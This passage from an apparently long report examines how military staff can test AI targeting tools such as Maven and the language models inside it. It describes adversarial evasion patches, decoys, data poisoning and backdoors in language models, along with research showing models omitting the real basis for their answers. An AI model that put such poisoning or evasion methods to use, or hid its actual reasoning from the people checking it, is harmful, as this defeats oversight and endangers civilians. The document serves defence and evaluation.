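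The rise in harm after Maven's arrival therefore does not show that AI caused it. Calculating deaths per strike does not rule out an effect either, because Maven was meant to find more targets faster. If it did, it led to some of the additional strikes, even if each strike was no more dangerous than before. Researchers would need to compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules, to separate the causes. The Pentagon may have the records for this, but which strikes used Maven remains secret. Shabibi acknowledges that this secrecy makes it nearly impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

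The study is stronger as a response to claims that AI has already made war safer for civilians. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians. The figures from Somalia don't support that claim, although the same confounding factors could have hidden a real benefit.

Manson's interviews suggest why Somalia was among the first places to get the software. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, called it "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars, and Manson writes that the operational risks of a mistake were lower there. Developers had also trained the first models on thousands of hours of Somali drone video, so the models may have worked better there than elsewhere. The people under the drones faced the same danger as people anywhere else, even if testing a new system where mistakes have fewer consequences for the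 force makes engineering sense.

These counts do not include the 2019 strike near the Syrian village of Barisha, which maimed Barakat and killed his friends Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo during the al-Baghdadi raid, but the strike shows what a log would have to record. Most American surveillance was trained on the compound when Maven detected the men's vehicle, and a table of classifier results would count that detection as a success. Only a record of what the commander saw and inferred after the detection could show whether the software contributed to a wrongful attack. The public learned of Maven's part in the strike from Manson's book in 2026.

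### Signs of decline and criteria for suspension

A staff can notice many problems well before a fatal mistake. The simplest sign is a change in how often analysts overturn a label. Suppose they usually overturn 20% of launcher labels. In a week with 200 such labels, they should overturn about 40, give or take 6. If they overturn 60, something has almost certainly changed, such as the weather, the enemy's camouflage or the model. In a week with only 20 labels, 6 reversals instead of the expected 4 would be very weak evidence of a change, because chance alone produces 6 or more in about one week out of five. Small units should therefore pool several weeks of results.

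A fall in the overturn rate also needs attention, because it may mean that analysts have stopped checking the system's flags. Other warning signs are a sudden change in the number of flags per hour of video, a growing share of images from conditions the testers never covered, and outside reports of harm at places the system had labelled as military.

The staff should decide before deployment which of these signs will make them suspend a label, a model or the whole system. During a campaign, there will always be a reason to continue for one more day, and the officers who depend on the system will have to argue for slowing their own operations. The limits below are invented examples, and each force would have to set its own.

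| Trigger | Immediate action | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts overturn more than 30% of at least 200 launcher labels | Treat launcher labels as unconfirmed leads | Testers find the cause, and a fresh sample meets the agreed limit |
| A new model goes into use without a retest | Return to the previous version | The new model passes the retest |
| The log stops recording model versions or users' decisions | Stop using new detections to support attacks | The log works again |
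| Credible evidence of an attack on a protected site, with a label or target record among the causes | Suspend that kind of label or record throughout the theatre | People outside the chain of command review the case and similar targets |

The last row is close to three measures that *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, finds missing from American policy: a required pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. Directive 3000.09 requires monitoring of weapons, and the Pentagon's AI principles require the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, but neither specifies when someone must switch it off.

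An enemy could stage an incident, or exaggerate a real one, to make the Americans switch off a useful system. That risk is a good reason to suspend only the affected label or type of record, and to let a provisional finding start a short pause while investigators look for more evidence. A suspension rule is still worth having, because an enemy can also exploit a system that keeps making the same mistake.

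The staff must also plan to attack fewer targets each day if the software is suspended. If 20 people with Maven have replaced 2,000 without it, those 20 cannot keep up the same pace manually. The commander needs to agree on the lower number with superiors before the campaign begins.

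## Judging advice from language models

An analyst who doubts that an object labelled "tank" is one can look at the image again or send a drone. But staff ask a language model which of 40 targets to strike first, what an enemy brigade will do next, or whether an attack would be lawful, and often nobody can find out the right answer, even after the war.

Suppose a model ranks a bridge above a fuel depot, the force destroys the bridge, and the enemy's advance stops. This doesn't show that the ranking was right, because the advance might have stopped anyway and nobody can observe what a strike on the depot would have done. The right ranking also depends on what the commander wants to achieve. Defense One (2026) criticises the use of Maven for putting tactics before strategy, with no "causal mechanism" linking targets to the aims of the war. If the staff have not written down how losing a bridge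 should change the enemy's behaviour, they have no standard for judging the ranking.

Advice about enemy intent is even harder to judge, because the enemy commander may be undecided or may change plans tomorrow. According to the Brennan Center, the Pentagon reportedly used AI in Iran even to evaluate whether attacks were legal. Legal advice is hard to judge for a different reason. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, so two careful lawyers can disagree about whether a strike is proportionate.

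Most targeting advice from language models includes factual claims that people can check. For example, a model may rank a bridge first among targets on the assumption that the bridge can carry tanks, and an engineer can find out whether it can.

### Claude inside Maven

Maven used Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, until the autumn of 2026. Analysts gathered satellite images and drone footage with Maven, then fed the data into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets, according to a BBC report that MyJoyOnline republished as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. A former Maven technology chief cited by CSIS said that language models could also find patterns over time in thousands of classifier detections and help analysts interpret an adversary's intent. Palantir's tools let users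 build their own functions on top of a language model without writing code. Each function needs its own test, because a reliable model can still give bad answers to a badly designed prompt.

The best-known claim about the effect of language models is that they raised the number of targets Maven processes from about 1,000 a day to 5,000. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) attributes this claim to Katrina Manson. CSIS cites an unnamed official in Manson's book who described a fivefold gain in speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

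The accounts disagree about the earlier figure. GZERO Media gives 1,000 targets a day as the capacity before language models. CSIS counts the 1,000 strikes on the first day in Iran, when Claude was already in use, as a tenfold gain from classifiers and language models together. That would put the earlier figure near 100. The accounts may disagree partly because they count different things, since a system can process many targets that nobody attacks. UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units* cites officials who said that Maven helped to strike more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, or about 500 a day. None of these accounts gives the share of the 5,000 that were valid targets.

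### When the supplier or the model changes

Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose and would not let a vendor dictate its operations, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. On 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the department to phase out Claude within six months and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Staff kept using Claude, including in operations against Iran, until about the end of September. On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Claude.

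Courts have reached different conclusions about the designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a California judge found one designation to be unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to block work the department considered authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version once deployed, but the court thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates.

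On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

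Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that Google, OpenAI and xAI had supplied replacements for Claude, and that the Pentagon was also running some open-weight models, including Nemotron from Nvidia. The people who build applications choose the model, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026), so two officers in one headquarters may get advice from different models. The Pentagon also has a separate portal, GenAI.mil, with models from OpenAI, xAI and Google. Testing a model there does not show how it performs inside Maven.

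Sankar, a contractor whose business benefits when customers can switch models easily, said the replacement had no operational impact. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, told the BBC that the slow removal showed such models "are not just plug and play". The quality of the advice can also change without affecting the pace of operations, and nobody has published a comparison of the old and new models on the same military tasks.

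*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds, Atalan and colleagues, 2025) suggests why a comparison is needed. It tested seven models on 400 crisis and diplomacy scenarios written by experts. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also tended to recommend less escalation when advising China or Russia than when advising the United States or Britain. Newer models have replaced all seven, but a staff could run the same kind of test before switching models.

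A military staff can't settle a dispute between its supplier and a ministry, but it can prepare for the effects. Neither of Anthropic's two restrictions covered ranking targets for a person to approve, so a staff should find out which tasks its supplier restricts and try those tasks on the model before a campaign. It should also keep a second model tested and ready, and ask the supplier for notice of every update. A supplier can't withdraw or alter a force's own copy of an open-weight model, but the force then has to find and fix the model's faults itself.

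Some NATO members have a similar worry about Maven as a whole. A Palantir executive has assured customers that neither the company nor the US government can switch it off remotely, according to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*. A customer would need the same assurance from the supplier of each language model inside Maven.

The staff's log should also include each prompt, source and answer, because the supplier may be unable to reconstruct them. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's chief executive said in June that he did not know whether Claude had been used in the Minab strike.

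### How the advice goes wrong

A language model generates text that is likely to follow from its prompt and training, but that text can be false. It may supply a unit number that appears in no report, or cite a real report for a claim the report does not support. Summaries make these errors harder to catch, because a general who reads a one-page brief may never see the reports behind it. A source told the BBC that officials often used Maven's language models for such briefs, which went up the chain of command.

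Models also tend to agree with the user. An officer who asks "Why is this building a headquarters?" will probably get reasons why it is one. The reply looks like independent support for the officer's guess. According to GZERO Media, by May 2026 the US military knew that models tend to agree with users, invent facts and favour escalation, but it did not have sufficient fixes.

The reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its answer. Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. These were not military questions, but a model's explanation of a target ranking could omit the real basis in the same way. For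 example, a model might rank a building first because it comes first in the file, but justify the ranking by the building's role in the enemy's supply lines.

Small changes in a question can change a language model's advice. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models for advice in a wargame and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. For most of the models, rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could alter the advice more than the models' built-in randomness did.

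The framing of a task also affects a model's advice. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when the game had a deadline. The sample is small, and models playing each other are very different from a staff ranking targets. Still, a headquarters that adds "we must decide within the hour" to its prompts should check whether those words change the answer.

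### Pfaff's case against relying on past performance

In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) argues that a good record is not enough to justify trust in advice about the future. He borrows the distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle, such as identifying a vehicle, has a right answer that more data can help to find. A mystery, such as predicting enemy intent, has no objectively correct solution. A successful plan may have rested on a chance correlation, so counting successes can lead people to trust the wrong system.

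He adds, following John Zerilli and colleagues, that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop checking it. This is true only if the decline in checking outweighs the drop in errors. If a system is wrong 20% of the time and staff catch 80% of its mistakes, 4% of its answers are mistakes that nobody catches. If a better system is wrong 2% of the time and staff catch only 10% of its mistakes, the figure is 1.8%. The better system is still safer, but by less than the tenfold drop in its error rate suggests.

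Pfaff proposes judging how well the whole arrangement of people, software and data fits its surroundings, rather than reliability alone. He says that under uncertainty, staff reason abductively, meaning they choose the most plausible explanation of incomplete evidence and revise it as more arrives. For example, if armoured vehicles are unusually far apart, their crews may be trying to avoid detection. The staff should therefore ask whether the system represents the situation well, helps them form good explanations, and improves with feedback.

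In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff divides this into 13 measures. The last column below assesses how far a staff could measure each one.

| Measure | What it covers | Can a staff measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Representational fit** | | |
| Fidelity | Accurate, current information at the right level of detail | Yes, by checking a sample |
| Efficiency and survivability | Low demand for power and bandwidth, few signals for the enemy to detect | Yes, with instruments |
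| Scalability and flexibility | Ability to add data and connect local events to the wider picture | Partly, by timing set tasks |
| Anomaly and trend detection | Ability to flag unusual patterns | Yes, with known anomalies |
| Uncertainty representation | Clear limits on what the system knows | Partly, by checking calibration |
| Intelligibility | Better human understanding, beyond a display of data | Partly, by testing staff with and without it |
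| **Inferential fit** | | |
| Plausibility | How well an explanation accounts for the evidence compared with its rivals | Mostly by judgement |
| Coherence | Consistency within the explanation and with existing knowledge | Partly, by counting contradictions |
| Contextual fit | Use of the factors that matter in the current situation | Mostly by judgement |
| Action-guiding value | Enough reduction in uncertainty for the commander to act | By judgement, and it varies with the commander |
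| **Output and adaptive fit** | | |
| Output quality | Appropriate, correct, timely and consistent decisions | Timeliness yes, the rest only afterwards, if ever |
| Feedback responsiveness | Improvement as results arrive | Partly, by checking whether corrected errors return |
| Reassessment capacity | New options and goals when circumstances change | Partly, since anyone can count options but not easily grade them |

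To judge advice about intent, a commander most needs the inferential measures, which are also the hardest to score. For plausibility, Pfaff suggests listing rival explanations, including that nothing unusual is happening, and having people score how well each explains the evidence. This is good practice if people write the rivals. If a language model writes the explanation, its rivals and the summary of the evidence, a high score may only show that the text is persuasive. Two officers can score separately and calculate Cohen's kappa to measure their agreement, but they may agree because the same fluent text persuaded them both.

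Pfaff wants staff to rescore the measures in every decision cycle and follow the trend. A rising trend could mean that the system has improved, that the enemy has weakened, or that the staff have grown used to the software. He defines a good-enough fit as one better than any competitor's and concedes that nobody can fully determine it before acting. Judging fit therefore still depends on a track record, but that of the whole headquarters. He also sets no passing scores for the measures, so a commander would have to set them.

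His distinction between puzzles and mysteries is also too sharp for many forecasts. Nobody can verify "the enemy intends to attack", but "the brigade will attack within 48 hours" will turn out true or false. Suppose a model gave an 80% probability to 50 such attacks, and 27 happened. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

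(27 × (0.8 − 1)² + 23 × (0.8 − 0)²) / 50 ≈ 0.32

A model's past forecasts can be judged by their Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability the model gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25. If the model's score is higher than that, the staff would do better to ignore its numbers. The score can include only forecasts whose outcomes become known. If a force strikes an enemy brigade because the model forecast an attack, nobody learns whether the brigade would have attacked, so that forecast has to be left out.

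### Five workable checks

A military staff can start by testing a language model on past cases whose outcomes are known, giving it only the reports available at the time and comparing its answers with what happened. A commercial model's training data may include accounts of famous battles, so the cases should come from exercises, secret files or events after its training ended. They should include some where the right answer was that the evidence was too thin.

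Testers can then plant errors in a copy of the files, never in the live database, and count how many the model flags. They might change a date, swap two place names or add a second report from the same informant. Even if the model catches all 20 planted errors, it could still miss up to about 14% of similar errors (the 95% upper confidence limit).

To test whether an answer is stable, the staff should try several neutral wordings of the question, change the order of the targets, and ask for the case against the first answer. To test the model's stated reasons, they can remove the evidence for one reason and see whether the recommendation changes.

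Every factual claim should link to the passage it came from. Someone has to open the link and read the passage, because the model may cite a real document that does not support the claim. Checking links will not show what the model left out, and hostile text planted in the sources needs separate defences.

Finally, an officer should write down an estimate before seeing the model's. Otherwise the model's answer becomes the starting point, and the officer may adjust it only a little. This takes time, so a busy staff might do it for the highest-ranked targets and a random sample of the rest. Having a second model check the first takes less effort, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistake.

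### The checks applied to a grain warehouse

Suppose that in August a model ranks a grain warehouse beside a railway first among 40 targets. Its output lists three reasons: the enemy stores artillery shells there; a nearby brigade has an 80% chance of attacking within 48 hours and will need the shells; and a night strike would be lawful because the building is empty after dark.

An intelligence officer who read the same reports beforehand had ranked the warehouse ninth and put the chance of an attack at 40%. The gap does not show who is right, but it justifies opening the links:

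| Claim | Linked source | What the source supports |
|---|---|---|
| The warehouse holds shells | Two informant reports and a drone image | One informant's story, told twice, and covered lorries unloading something |
| The brigade will attack | An intercepted request for fuel | The brigade may move, in any direction |
| The building is empty at night | A patrol report from February | It was empty on one winter night |

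The staff then ask for the ranking again, using five neutral wordings of the question. The warehouse comes first in two and between fourth and twelfth in the others. When the staff remove the duplicate informant report and repeat all five, the warehouse never rises above eighth, so its high ranking depended heavily on counting one story twice.

In the past cases scored above, 27 of the 50 attacks that the model forecast at 80% took place, so the chance of an attack is closer to even and not far from the officer's 40%. In an earlier test, the model flagged 11 of 20 planted out-of-date notes about who used a building. That it did not warn about the February report is therefore little reassurance, particularly as workers may be unloading grain all night during the harvest.

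The legal adviser finds that the draft justification does not address whether civilians depend on the grain, a problem that none of the links could have shown. The law of war gives special protection to food supplies that civilians need to survive.

The commander delays the strike and sends a drone to watch the warehouse overnight. If it films crates of shells and no workers, the case for an attack becomes much stronger. The commander would still have to weigh the benefit of destroying the shells against the loss of the grain.

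## Checking resistance to deception and tampering

The grain warehouse reached the top of the list without any enemy involvement. But an enemy who knew how the staff worked could have produced the duplicated informant report on purpose by telling two people the same story.

Ordinary tests estimate how often a system is wrong when nobody is trying to mislead it. Suppose one pattern of camouflage net always hides a launcher from a classifier, and 5% of the launchers in the test have that net. The classifier finds 94.7% of the others, so the testers correctly report a recall of 90%. If the enemy discovers which net works and puts it on 80% of its launchers, recall drops to 19%. The enemy may not need a spy to discover this, because it can try several nets and see which launchers survive.

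Average performance is therefore a poor guide to how the system will perform against an opponent who adapts and decides how often it meets its worst case. Pfaff and colleagues advise users to expect constant attacks and look for ways to detect their effects.

### Where an enemy can interfere

| Point of attack | What an enemy could do | Access needed | What an operator might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
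| The scene | Hide vehicles, set up decoys or alter a vehicle's appearance | Its own vehicles and ground | Fewer detections than other intelligence suggests, or launchers that never move |
| Sensor signals | Jam a sensor or transmit false navigation signals | A transmitter within range | Gaps, noise or positions that jump |
| Data feeds | Delay, alter or replace images and reports | The network or an outside supplier of data | Two sources that disagree about one place |
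| Training data | Add false examples or change labels | A labelling contractor, a public image collection or stored operator clicks | Often nothing |
| The model and its updates | Replace or alter the model file | The supplier or the update channel | A change in behaviour after an update, or nothing |
| Documents for a language model | Plant false claims or hidden instructions | Any source the staff collect from | An answer that rests on a few unfamiliar documents |

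Attacks on the scene require the least access, and armies practised them long before AI. Attacks on training data and models require much more access, but one success could affect every headquarters that uses the model.

### Camouflage and decoys

Ihor Matviyuk told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because of camouflage. This is the only estimate from a current battlefield. He gave no count to support it, and other systems may do better. Still, his remark suggests that a force should worry about ordinary camouflage, such as nets and branches, before computer-designed patterns.

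Decoys cause the opposite error. In April 2026, American intelligence reports described significant numbers of Iranian decoys, including dummy missile launchers, according to The Zambian Observer's *U.S. Intelligence*, which summarises a New York Times article. Analysts could not tell how many of the launchers that had been hit were real.

Precision shows the problem better than recall. If an enemy has 20 launchers and 60 good decoys, and a classifier flags 90% of each, it flags 18 launchers and 54 decoys. Recall is still 90%, but precision is only 25%. A force that attacks 40 of the flagged objects at random will destroy about ten launchers and may report 40. If developers train the next model on that report, it will be even more likely to flag decoys.

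Rumours of decoys can also protect an army, because an attacker who expects dummies may hold fire on real launchers. During the war, social media users claimed that Iran had a fleet of 900,000 inflatable dummies and shared a video of a tank inflating. The video was an AI fake, according to The National's *Inflatable tanks and cardboard ayatollahs* (2026).

A second type of sensor is the usual defence. A plywood launcher has no warm engine, and an inflatable one reflects radar differently from steel, though a better decoy may include a heater and metal panels. Suppose a daylight camera and a thermal camera each have 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, and make unrelated mistakes. The staff can combine them in two ways:

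| Rule | Recall | False positive rate | What the enemy must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag only if both cameras detect a launcher | 81% | 0.25% | Fool both to make a decoy work, but only one to hide a launcher |
| Flag if either camera detects a launcher | 99% | 9.75% | Fool both to hide a launcher, but only one to make a decoy work |

As with alert thresholds, the looser rule suits sending a drone for another look, and the stricter one suits an attack.

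The second look takes time. At a 2026 exercise in Morocco, an American officer said that his staff had made a decision in three minutes that might have taken two or three hours five years earlier (CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026)). Adding a ten-minute drone pass would stretch those three minutes to thirteen, and a real launcher might drive away in that time.

Some responses to camouflage also increase the danger to civilians. If crews disguise launchers as lorries, developers can retrain the model to find the disguised launchers, but the retrained model will probably flag more real lorries too. The staff should measure that increase before accepting the new model.

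### How an evasion attack works

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and alters its input until the output changes. The attacker might edit a digital image or attach a printed pattern to a vehicle. Such attacks are possible because classifiers respond to pixel patterns that matter little to people, so a change that looks harmless can make a classifier assign an object to a different category.

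An attacker with **white-box** access has a copy of the model and can calculate which changes affect its output most. In a **black-box** attack, the attacker has no copy, but may practise on a similar model and hope that the result transfers. An enemy may gain white-box access when a drone crashes behind its lines, which is why the sample model card from Pfaff and colleagues has a line for whether the enemy has captured any device that contains the model.

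Two early experiments made these attacks famous, and Pfaff and colleagues retell both loosely. They say that tiny pixel changes made algorithms mistake pandas for monkeys. In the original experiment, reported in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added faint noise to a photograph that a classifier had labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The classifier then labelled it "gibbon", which is an ape, not a monkey, with 99.3% confidence. An enemy who can only paint a vehicle has a harder task than the experimenters, who changed the image file itself.

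Pfaff and colleagues also describe a small piece of tape that made self-driving cars read a stop sign as a 60-mile-per-hour sign. The closest original experiment is in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), by Eykholt and colleagues. They put black and white stickers on a stop sign outdoors, and a research classifier read it as a 45-mile-per-hour sign in 84.8% of the video frames they filmed from a moving vehicle. The experiment tested a classifier, not a self-driving car.

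### Whether image attacks survive outside the laboratory

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether published attacks could hide road signs from four commercial car models. They had no access to the cars' software. The attacks had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations of attack, sign and car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

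That average is reassuring only if the enemy chooses at random, because an enemy who could test all 30 combinations would use the ones that worked. The attacks that did work were highly reliable, in one case against a function where the original paper would have predicted less than 20% success.

Wang and colleagues trace much of the failure to memory. Once a car detects a sign, it keeps the sign on record until the car has passed it. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed every time the car might detect it, while a fake sign needs to be detected only once. If an attack hides a sign in 90% of independent looks, the sign has only a 35% chance of staying hidden through ten of them. A fake sign that works in just 10% of looks has a 65% chance of being detected at least once in ten. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, the success rates of some attacks fell from about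 50% to 90% under earlier measures to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

A launcher would be harder to hide from a targeting map that keeps a box on the screen after one detection, but a bus mistaken once for a launcher could stay on the map for hours. The software should therefore require repeated detections before it creates a lasting box, and show how many it has.

Results are mixed for aerial cameras, which see vehicles from further away. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports field tests, credited to work from 2022, with printed patterns on and around three real cars filmed from about 40 and 60 metres up. The detector's confidence fell to between 20% and 75% of its normal level, but the results do not give the share of cars it missed. If a detector normally gave a car a score of 90% and reported everything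 above 50%, the strongest effect would hide the car by cutting its score to 18%, but with the weakest the car would still be detected, at about 68%.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, tested a decal in simulation with the camera looking almost straight down. It fooled one model in 69% of cases from 19 to 30 metres but in only 4% from 50 to 63 metres, because each pixel covers more ground from higher up and the pattern blurs. A long lens could restore the lost detail, so flying high is not a defence in itself.

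They then printed the decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them at distances that matched the simulated altitudes. The decal failed in all 21 usable pairs of photographs. By the same calculation as for error-free performance tests, the true success rate could be as high as 13%, which is above the 12% the simulation predicted. The photographs also came from only seven poses. If all the photographs of a pose succeed or fail together, the upper limit is about 35%. The test therefore did not show that printing defeats the attack.

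Both aerial papers suggest that much of the effect comes from covering part of the vehicle with anything. For object detectors, Shrestha and colleagues attribute between half and nine-tenths of the raw success rate to the presence of an object of that size. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, an optimised roof pattern cut a standard detection score from 56% to 6%, but a random pattern cut it to 20%. A supplier who demonstrates a defence should also test it against a random pattern, because otherwise the demonstration may only show that the model can detect partly covered cars.

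On this evidence, a printed pattern is an unreliable way to hide from an aerial classifier, especially if the attacker has no copy of the model. But all these experiments used civilian or research models, so they can't show how well a military classifier would resist a well-funded enemy who has captured a copy of it.

### Defences against altered appearance

Developers can add attacked images to the training data (adversarial training). This helps most against attacks that resemble the added images, takes more computing, and often lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Other software looks for a suspicious patch and removes it before the model classifies the image. It can also erase a real marking, such as the red cross on an ambulance, so testers need to include protected symbols in the test images. Shrestha and colleagues suspect that printable decals, which have less fine detail, may be harder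 for some of these programs to find, but they did not test this.

Woo and Lee recommend checking whether a detection is consistent across video frames, because a pattern that fools the model from one angle may fail from another. An operator might see the label flicker between "launcher" and "truck" as the drone circles. The check needs several views, which a single satellite image cannot provide.

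Pfaff and colleagues suggest running more than one model at once to detect errors. Disagreement between models is a useful warning, but running several requires more computing and more reviews. Models trained on the same images may share a weakness, so the second should be trained on different data if possible.

Heat maps that highlight the parts of an image behind a label may falsely reassure an analyst who expects a hostile decal to light up. Shrestha and colleagues examined such maps and found that the decal mainly suppressed the evidence for the vehicle underneath it, rather than drawing the model's attention to itself. If the attack succeeds completely, no box appears to prompt anyone to open the heat map, and the vehicle can be found only by searching unflagged images.

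### False signals and altered feeds

An enemy can also interfere with the data about the vehicle instead of the vehicle itself. False navigation signals may shift a drone's reported position by several hundred metres. Even if the classifier correctly identifies a launcher, the map will then show it on the wrong farm. Software can check the position by comparing the video with known roads and buildings, but this works poorly over desert or snow, where there are few landmarks.

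Satellite images can now be manipulated too. *לא רק טילים ומטוסים* (2026), an article from the Israeli news site ynet, describes AI-altered satellite pictures, dummy targets and psychological campaigns in the war between Israel, the United States and Iran. It does not show that an altered picture reached a targeting system. The risk is greatest when staff take images from social media or a reseller without knowing who has handled them.

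A sensor can digitally sign an image by attaching a code computed from the image and a secret key. If the image is changed later, the code will no longer match it. The force has to protect and replace the keys, and older sensors, allied feeds and commercial suppliers may not support signatures. A signature also can't expose a decoy, because a genuine photograph of a plywood launcher will have a valid signature.

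An event may have happened even if an image of it is fake. An analyst at the defence publisher Janes told The National that an AI-made picture of damage to an American naval base in Bahrain closely matched what had happened. Staff who find a fake should remove it as evidence and then look for independent evidence about the place. If they mark the claim as disproved, an enemy could discredit true reports by circulating fake pictures of the same events.

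### Data poisoning

In a poisoning attack, the attacker puts false examples into the training data before the model reaches the headquarters. Pfaff and colleagues warn that this could teach a classifier to ignore a whole class of object. An ordinary test would probably catch that, since recall for the class would fall sharply. A **backdoor** is harder to find because the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears, such as a phrase in a document or a marking on a roof.

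Diluting false examples in a large training set may offer less protection than it seemed to until recently. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250, although these made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

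Random inspection is very unlikely to find poisoned documents at that scale. If all the documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest training set contained roughly 155 million documents. A reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would have less than a 2% chance of finding even one of the 250 poisoned documents.

A targeting classifier's image collection may be far smaller. The one on the sample model card has 15,000 images. If 250 of those were poisoned, a random check of 200 would include at least one poisoned image about 97% of the time, though the reviewer would still have to recognise it. But 250 may not be the right number for image classifiers, because Souly and colleagues tested only language models. Their trigger produced gibberish, which users would notice at once. A backdoor that quietly lowered the rank of certain targets would be more dangerous, and the experiment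 does not show how many documents that would take.

The attacker's easiest way into the data is through public collections. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security research, cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of the public LAION-400M set, or some 40,000 of its roughly 400 million web images, for around $60. This is possible because such a set is a list of web addresses, and the content at an address can change after the list's makers have checked it. For a classified collection, the more likely routes are a labelling contractor or the stored clicks of operators.

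An enemy can influence the training data without breaking into any system, by choosing what to park where drones will film it. If every new launcher parked in view has a white stripe and the hidden ones do not, the model may learn to identify launchers by the stripe.

Provenance records are the main defence. A stored checksum, a short code computed from a file, shows whether the file has changed since somebody checked it. Keeping records and checksums takes discipline more than money, but neither helps if the source was hostile from the start. A test set that a separate team collected and guards can reveal broad damage, but it won't reveal a backdoor unless it happens to contain the trigger.

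Further training on clean data is a partial remedy for backdoors. It gradually weakened those that Souly and colleagues studied, at rates that varied with how the poisoned data had been mixed in. If developers know when the contamination began, retraining from a copy of the data made before that date is safer, but they lose all data collected since and have to repeat the tests.

### The supplied model and its updates

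An attacker can alter the finished model without touching the training data. This might happen at the supplier, on a website that hosts open-weight models, or on the way to the headquarters. A signature on the model file protects it in transit, but a supplier that has been infiltrated will unknowingly sign the altered file.

The Department of War's new software rules, *DoWI 8430.01* (2026), dated 8 September, address part of this. They require an accurate list of components for the software they cover, a record of where the software came from and how developers built it, and protection against tampering during its creation and distribution. Vendors must report critical or actively exploited vulnerabilities within a set time. For open-source components, officials must examine who controls the project and whether a foreign adversary might influence it.

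Another paragraph requires a record of the models, versions and significant data sets that developers "used to generate or test software". This record would help trace a poisoned model to every system that includes it. But the paragraph is in a section on AI in software development, and its wording most clearly covers an AI model that writes code. It is doubtful whether it also covers the images used to train a launcher classifier. A commander should ask for that record explicitly and not assume that compliance with the instruction guarantees it.

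The instruction also requires continuous or periodic adversarial security testing, including tests of source code and running applications. This helps protect against intruders, but a team could complete all of it without testing the classifier on decoys. The Pentagon's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) covers security risks in AI systems more broadly, so the staff can ask the supplier what its assessment under that guide included.

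These records take work to maintain and slow updates. If they leak, an enemy can use them to choose which components to study. A force may reasonably accept a shorter review for an urgent repair, provided that it can return to the previous version.

### Hostile text aimed at language models

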